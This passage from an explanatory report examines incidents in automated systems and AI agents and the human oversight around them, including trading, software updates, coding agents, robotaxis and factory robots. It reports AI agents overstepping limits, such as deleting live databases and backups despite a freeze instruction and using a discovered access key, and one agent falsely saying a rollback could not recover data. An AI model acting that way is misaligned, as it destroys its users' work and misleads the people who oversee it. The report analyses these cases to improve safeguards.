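Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This restored the faulty old code but left the marker in the orders, so orders with the marker activated the old code on those servers too. Disconnecting the program from the market would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for when staff should do that.

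Installing the code in stages didn't reveal the fault either, because the trading programme it was written for didn't open until 1 August. A staged release can reveal a fault only if the early stages include the kind of work that triggers it.

Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error, starting 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and lagged during heavy trading. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed the limit within the first second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced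 it.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a system traded on leftover test data. It corrected that system but did not ask whether others could also send wrong orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case (SEC, 2013), a small amount compared with that year's trading loss.

### Two files that spread too fast

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside the Windows operating system and frequently receives files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

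Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it. Many that had received it crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. About 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July.

The cause was a mismatch that had existed for months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last piece, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked new files was also written as if all 21 would be supplied, and it passed the faulty file. Customers could choose to run older versions of the main software, but they still received new attack files immediately, including the faulty one. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged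 releases for these files and given customers more control over them.

The faulty file was unrelated to the AI models in CrowdStrike's product. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, the file that failed was the input to a machine-learning model that scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot. Cloudflare rebuilds this "feature file", which lists the traits the model uses, every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

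Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) reports that a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 filled this file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 features and accepted at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, so the software crashed and websites showed error pages.

An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers weren't confident of the cause until 13:37. Only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped new files at 14:24 and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. A year later, when nationwide outages raised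 a similar suspicion, US security officials told Congress that routine maintenance and patching were responsible (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked bots could turn away real people. This failure is arguably more worrying for anyone who oversees AI, because engineers might have taken much longer to notice it if the newer version hadn't crashed at the same time.

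Both companies send out files quickly because attackers change tactics quickly, so a release over several days would leave customers exposed. But sending each file to 1 per cent of machines for five minutes first would probably have caught both faults, since each made machines crash soon after the file arrived.

### Agents with access to live data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The freeze was only a written request to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin also reported that the agent then generated a message that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but a rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would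 separate test databases from live ones.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the database, and also deleted the backups. These details come from a community blog and are less certain than the deletion itself.

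In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a September allegation that another agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

The problem extends beyond software companies. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish competition show. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, someone had given the agent access to the production server, and months of work were lost. The backup reportedly failed.

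Nobody can read an alert and stop an agent in nine seconds. Even OpenAI's 35-second central stop would have been too late for PocketOS. Protection has to be in place beforehand, and the simplest kind is a backup that the agent can't delete with its credentials.

### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times blamed AI for a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to Reuters' summary of the newspaper's account, a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

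Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It wrote that the failure affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had inquired about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. In a fuller statement quoted by The Decoder (2026), Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* gives a different summary of the reporting, in which Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

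These accounts largely fit together, since the role limited what Kiro could delete but left the decision to Kiro. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but an engineer asked to make a small change might have been much less likely to delete the whole environment. Outsiders can't judge this because Amazon's published rebuttal doesn't say what Kiro did. Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

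A second dispute began in March 2026, after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Ars Technica (2026) reported that Amazon would require approval from senior engineers for changes made with AI's help, and quoted an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent "trend of incidents". Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

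Even on Amazon's account, this incident shows how advisory use of AI can go wrong. The AI's advice could affect the website only through a person, who still carried out the mistake. Amazon acknowledged that its systems then let the error spread further than it should have.

### From first sign to recovery

The cases with official orders or detailed post-mortems fill most of this table. The agent cases leave many gaps.

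| Case | Authority held by the software | First sign of trouble | Time to detect | Time to stop | Time to recover | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Sending orders to the market | E-mails 89 minutes before opening | Staff saw unusual positions at the opening | About 45 minutes | No figure | Completed trades; over $460 million lost |
| CrowdStrike | Loading files deep inside Windows | Computers crashing | No figure | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines online by 29 July | Lost working time |
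| Cloudflare | Sending a file to the whole network | Website errors | 3 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes | 3 hours for most traffic; 5 hours 38 minutes for everything | Failed visits and logins |
| Replit | Changing a live database | Missing data | No figure | No figure | Rollback worked; no time given | Little, by Lemkin's account |
| Amazon's Kiro | Changing a live system under an engineer's role | No figure | No figure | No figure | 13 hours, as reported | Lost hours of service |
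| PocketOS | Deleting data with a key it found | Missing data | No figure | Deletion finished in 9 seconds | No confirmed figure | Unclear; backups reportedly deleted |
| Swedish TV show | Access to the production server | Missing footage | No figure | No figure | No figure | Months of editing, as reported |

Cloudflare's engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong but took two hours to find out what, so faster detection alone would have helped little. A simple rule to restore the last file known to work whenever errors rise sharply, and look for the cause afterwards, could have shortened the outage. Such a rule has risks, because the previous version may also be dangerous, as it was at Knight. This is one more reason to rehearse rollbacks.

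### Three causes that reports tend to mix

Headline writers often blame "AI" for incidents that had several causes. It helps to distinguish between model error (a wrong answer or harmful action), excessive permissions, which let the harmful action take effect, and weak release practice, which lets an untested change reach every system at once.

The Knight, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare incidents involved weak release practices and no model error. Cloudflare's model received a faulty input file. A company that monitors only a model's accuracy can miss this kind of failure, so it also has to check the files and databases connected to the model.

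The deletions at Replit and PocketOS involved both model error and excessive permissions, and the Kiro interruption apparently did too. The Amazon retail incident began with wrong advice from an AI tool, and weak limits on the engineer's change made it worse.

Restricting an agent's permissions is usually the best first step. An engineer can remove an agent's right to delete a database and confirm in a minute that the deletion now fails, whereas no test can confirm that a model will never attempt it. But an agent that can't delete anything can't clean up old data, so a person has to do that work or approve it. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a company may respond by giving them broader access, and the remaining mistakes could then do more harm.

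### How people approve and interrupt agents

The usual remedy for a risky permission is to require a person's approval. The most detailed data on how people use approvals comes from logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

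In effect, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic plausibly interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions therefore show that people are present and care about the result, but don't show that they would catch a dangerous command. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

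Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest (87 per cent). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see the checks that customers applied elsewhere.

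Anthropic (2026) gave Stanford researchers access to summarised usage data, and they found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of Claude conversations. They counted a task as consequential if it affected others or was hard to undo. This finding doesn't conflict with the 0.8 per cent figure, because a conversation about a legal dispute can be consequential even if the AI only writes text. But it is a reason not to treat 0.8 per cent as the share of AI work that matters.

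Later data on approval are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them. As with the prison assessments in Catalonia, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

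Combining the two checks would have added little. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers might also have been more careful with their own data. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain such a large difference, and the fall during a session fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues described.

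Outside the experiment, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

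Auto mode hands control back to a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That person gets the cases the automatic system couldn't resolve, an arrangement Bainbridge criticised, but won't already have approved 50 routine requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The difference between the rejection rates for plans and individual actions suggests asking them to review a whole plan, with the deletions clearly marked, though users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

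### Incidents that nobody publishes

Public incidents can't show how often AI agents cause harm. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has a reason to look for cases, but the bigger problem is that nobody knows how many went unreported. The total would be 1,880 if one incident in ten becomes public, and 188,000 if one in 1,000 does.

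The number of agent actions is also missing, so the incident rate can't be calculated. 1,880 incidents would be about one in 5 million actions if agents had taken 10 billion, but about one in 5,000 if they had taken 10 million. Anthropic's sample can't supply the rate, because it covers one supplier's traffic and doesn't count harmful outcomes.

The cases that become public are skewed. Nearly half the actions in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and developers often post about their mishaps online. A logistics company whose agent sends a lorry to the wrong depot can fix the problem with a phone call and has no reason to tell anyone. The SEC could examine Knight's controls because a rule required brokers to have them, but a small company that loses its database may not be accountable to any regulator.

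Dramatic failures also attract more attention than slow ones. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds, especially one that then apologises, makes a better headline than an agent that gives thousands of repairs slightly the wrong priority, although the second could do more harm in total. The coverage can also be careless. Mallett's article says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but the agent only ran on an Anthropic model.

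Near misses are even harder to find. Anthropic describes three from its own offices, including one in which Claude tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 groups of processes and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Other companies could learn from such events by recording every action that a check blocked or a person reversed, along with the total number of actions. If they published both counts, outsiders could calculate how often actions are blocked or reversed.

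## Incident reports from driverless fleets and other city services

Driverless fleets are the best-documented case of many AI units working in a city under a few remote supervisors, because their failures happen in public. Bystanders can see a driverless taxi stop in a junction, whereas a company can keep quiet about an AI agent that deletes a file. Most of the detail concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu.

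### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a question when it needs information, a staff member answers, and the car can use or reject the answer. A human is in the loop for that one decision. But if the car's software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no question, and there may be nobody watching the car.

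Remote staff can do very little to move a car themselves. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's US staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but had only done so in training. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* and found that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies refused to reveal how often their cars need help.

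The companies also assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker, which shows that human approval can introduce errors as well as catch them.

As of 17 February 2026, the date of the latest staffing figures, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, although parked cars need no help and some of the 70 deal with collisions and emergency services. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty. If every request took one minute (an illustrative figure), staff working without a pause could answer fewer than two requests per ride. That capacity is enough on an ordinary day if most rides need no help,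 but it leaves limited room for a surge.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, many cars sent requests at about the same time, and some waited at junctions for an answer.

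Waymo at first declined to give the state regulator the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released some figures three weeks later in a filing, Waymo (2026). The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

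| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Signals start to go dark; the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
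| 17:32 | The city tells driverless-car companies to keep away from a fire in Chinatown |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers phone Waymo because a car is blocking a fire crew; one is still on hold at 17:53 |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops rather than cars. It also reported that people had to fetch cars at least 63 times.

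The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of these 42 blocked public transport. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. They also received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual that day. The city's count is probably too low because staff put their normal duties before paperwork.

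The reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides, but hundreds of cars may still have had to park or return to base through the same dark junctions. An earlier suspension would have left fewer cars to clear, and Waymo had known since about 15:00 that the power cut was affecting its own buildings.

Direct contact from the mayor was twice the city's most reliable way to get Waymo to act. An earlier warning came during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* reports that in December the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately.

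Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The timeline mostly supports this, since the cars could cross dark traffic signals but Waymo couldn't respond to their requests fast enough. The software's design still mattered, because each car sent its requests separately. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

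Missy Cummings, whose work added waiting time to the fan-out formula, wants the US government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Backup staff would shorten the queue for remote help but would need other work on ordinary days.

### The fixes and the regulators

Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as having a power cut, so that cars there don't need to ask remote staff, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This prevents the queue by removing human review, which may well be the right choice given the 7,000 crossings. To judge how much it reduces safety, an outsider would need to know how often staff had told a car not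 to go, and Waymo's accounts don't include that number.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid rides. Neither agency appears to have published formal findings on the power cut. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV knew about immobilised cars only from social media and the news. The CPUC did collect data on stops, but San Francisco could not get the details because Waymo claimed they were confidential.

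CPUC staff approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut. Staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that road safety was the DMV's job and that local control belonged in a separate proceeding. Staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and found its answer responsive.

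The DMV's April 2026 rules address several of these problems. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and their cars must leave an officially closed emergency zone within two minutes (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). They must also report immobilised cars and state whether several stopped at once.

However, the reporting rule counts a car as immobilised only if someone has to fetch it or drive it away, which would exclude more than 96 per cent of the San Francisco stops. A car could block an ambulance for ten minutes, get an answer from remote staff and drive on without appearing in these reports.

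### Wuhan and the July congestion

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping on roads across Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A police officer estimated that at least 100 were affected (The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), out of more than 1,000 in the city. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

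Passengers had mixed success in getting help. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), one passenger recalls a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out. An iFeng column, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

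The column attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were. This fits the agent's explanation, but Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September. If the column is right, more staff would have helped only in San Francisco, where staff were too busy to answer the questions the cars sent. The cars in Wuhan could not reach staff at all.

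In both cities, the cars' fallback was to stop. Stopping is often sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a fast road, and a hundred stopped cars can overwhelm the crews who move them. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require cars to cope on their own when they lose their connection or remote help fails.

China stopped issuing new driverless licences after the failure (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*) and allowed them again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. Regulators may have seen a technical explanation in private, but without a public one, other cities can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

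Evidence about congestion involving Waymo cars in July 2026 is much weaker. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Cause Emergency Disruptions and Traffic Chaos* is an AI-written database entry that mentions congestion during large events in US cities. It gives no number of cars, timeline or technical cause, and it combines the congestion with incidents in which passengers fell asleep. The entry justifies looking for better records, but it can't show whether the cars failed together or were caught in a crowd.

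### Freeways, recalls and the safety record

California barred Waymo from the state's freeways under an order that took effect on 11 November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

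Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May. The company made changes and in June recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem. Recalling a driverless fleet often means sending a software update to every car. One update can correct a fault throughout the fleet, but an incomplete one leaves every car with the same weakness. The November incidents suggest that Waymo's correction was incomplete, although the cars may have failed at the later closures for a different reason.

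These failures don't settle whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. According to the California State Assembly, companies have reported 218 injury crashes to the federal road-safety regulator since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals cover the whole industry and aren't compared with human drivers' crashes over the same distance. If a hypothetical fleet had 20 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100, a fault shared by its cars would have to cause 80 more to cancel the advantage.

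A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a failure like the one in San Francisco, because an average doesn't show whether faults occur separately or together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, and ten would stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 cars on one day in every 1,000, the average is still one stall per day, but the whole fleet blocks the streets about every three years.

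Injury-crash rates also leave out harm to a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance delayed by stopped driverless cars. Cities therefore need a second measure, such as the largest number of cars stopped at once and the time it took to clear them. They could use it to decide how many cars a company may run in one district. Removing all driverless cars would be a poor response to this risk if human drivers then caused more injuries.

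### Who could see the fault and who could stop it

| Event | Local officials | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | Saw blocked streets; could phone Waymo, send warnings or move individual cars | Saw requests rise; could suspend the service | The DMV relied on public reports; it could only suspend or revoke a permit |
| Wuhan stoppage | Heard from the public; could rescue passengers and direct traffic | Could send staff and suspend the service | Stopped new licences across China afterwards |
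| California freeways | Highway patrol officers encountered a car on the road | Could pause freeway rides everywhere | Could bar freeway driving and leave city service running |

The officials who first dealt with the blocked roads did not control the fleets. In San Francisco, even a correct warning did not keep a car away from a fire. The DMV had more options in November because its April rules allow partial restrictions. In 2025, using its formal powers would have put Waymo's whole service at stake. A DMV order can prevent the next incident but is too slow to end one in progress.

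### Other city services

A correction can also fail to reach the people who need it. In October 2025, an AI camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal, who hadn't realised this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more police, and officers handcuffed the student at gunpoint. The supplier, Omnilert, argued that its process had worked as intended because a person had checked the image. The reviewer was right, but the check didn't protect the student because the people acting on the alert didn't learn in time that it had been cancelled. A system could prevent this by withholding alerts until someone has reviewed them, but this would delay the response to a real gun.

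Some reported "smart city" failures may not involve AI. A report in the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026) attributes disabled traffic signals in Chennai in July to technical faults, and also cites an expired maintenance contract. Neither its headline nor its summary mentions AI, so there is no basis for counting the outage as an AI failure. The case is still a warning for cities that buy AI signal control, which also stops working if nobody maintains the lamps and cables.

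One of the best-documented failures in emergency dispatch involved no machine learning. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced software that assigned ambulances automatically. The official inquiry found that the software needed almost perfect information about where the ambulances were. When that information was wrong, the software made poor assignments and sent staff more exception messages than they could handle. Unanswered messages scrolled off their screens, and delays led more callers to ring again. As in San Francisco, requests for human help piled up when staff were busiest.

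Public accounts of AI failures in water systems are even harder to find. This may be partly because water systems make limited use of AI; the AI sewer controller described earlier ran only in simulation. But the public would also find faults harder to recognise. Anyone can see a driverless car blocking a junction, but a sewer overflow caused by an AI starting the pumps too late looks much like one caused by heavy rain, and only the utility's logs could show the difference.

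## Factory robots in injury records, investigations and safety rules

When a factory robot crushes someone, the accident leaves an injury record and often prompts an investigation. These records show fairly consistently that robots are most dangerous to the people who fix them, but they seldom show whether AI was involved.

### What the injury records count

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the fullest count of deaths, 41 in 26 years, based on a search of descriptions in the national register of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

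The true share of deaths involving maintenance is probably higher, because many early descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 later deaths, which were described in more detail. Layne also cites findings from Japan and Sweden that many robot injuries happen during repair, testing, setup and programming.

Fences and light curtains protect people outside a robot cell, but someone clearing a jam has to go inside. That person's main protection is isolation, which means cutting the power and locking the switch so nobody can turn it back on. The term for this in US safety rules is lockout/tagout.

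Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 among injuries serious enough for employers to report to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54, which mainly involved amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly involved broken legs and feet. The researchers want guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system that reliably recognises a whole person may still miss a finger.

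Most robot injuries are milder. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved at most a week off work. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, such as those from lifting parts, and a tenth were for slips, trips and falls. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed, which is plausible, but the fall is in total claims, not in claims per robot or per hour worked. In 55 per cent of cases they couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage.

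Counts from different countries are hard to compare. South Korea recorded 355 robot casualties from 2011 to 2020, of which 29 (8 per cent) were deaths, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Ohio data contain one claim for death benefits. This difference may reflect what was counted rather than deadlier robots in South Korea, because the Ohio claims include many cuts and bruises that other statistics may leave out.

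### The man and the box in Goseong

The Asia Business Daily reported a death on 7 November 2023 at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, where a robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. A company that installs such robots had sent an employee to check whether it was working properly. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, gives the police's reconstruction. Security video indicated that the man approached the robot holding a box, which probably triggered the sensor designed to identify boxes. The robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

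Police at first believed that the sensor had misidentified the man as a box. A police official later told the Associated Press that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The head of investigations added that the robot was not AI-powered.

If the sensor detected a real box, it made no perception error, and a more accurate model might also have started the arms. The man needed a safeguard that stopped the robot from moving while anyone was within reach. Police suspected human error more than a machine fault, but they were still investigating both when they described the incident. Their account doesn't establish whether the cell had a working fence or why the robot had power.

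The cause of a similar death in Western Australia is clearer. WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) reports that a machine operator at a fertiliser factory accidentally activated a light sensor, and a palletising robot's arm trapped the operator against steel rollers. The robot had not been isolated from its power supply, and a gap in the guard fence let people squeeze through without setting off any safety device.

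The AI Incident Database still contains the first version of the Goseong story. Its entry, *インシデント 599* (Incident 599), summarises reports that the robot couldn't tell the man from a box, and lists an unknown developer of an "AI system". A count of the database's entries would therefore include a robot that the police said had no AI.

Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* that official US injury records lack a standard code even for robots, so researchers have to search for words such as "robot". Layne thought most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots. These data therefore can't show whether AI makes robots safer or more dangerous. To find out, investigators would have to record the model version, what the sensors detected, the model's resulting output, and which safety functions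 were on.

### A forklift that restarted by itself

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reproduces the account that state investigators wrote from preliminary data.

The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensor detected an obstacle, probably a strip of plastic wrapping stuck to the raised forks. The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything, but investigators believe the coordinator reached under the forks without doing so. The coordinator's body was outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task and lowered the forks. A colleague pressed the emergency stop when the forklift began moving again, but it was too late.

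The sensor's readings of the plastic were correct both times. A blind spot combined with an automatic restart caused the coordinator's death. A more accurate model using the same sensor would still not have detected the coordinator.

The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks. These may help, but training did not prevent the first robot death that US government researchers investigated, in 1984. The worker had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. A reset button placed where the user can see under the forks would protect workers who forget the manual.

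### Four safety functions

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition absorbed earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Four of its safety functions are especially relevant to supervision:

| Function | What triggers it | What it does | How work resumes |
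|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Stops the robot and other linked hazards | A person resets the button, then gives a separate start command |
| Protective stop | Usually a gate switch, light curtain or scanner | Stops the robot before someone reaches the danger | By hand, or automatically where nobody could be inside unnoticed |
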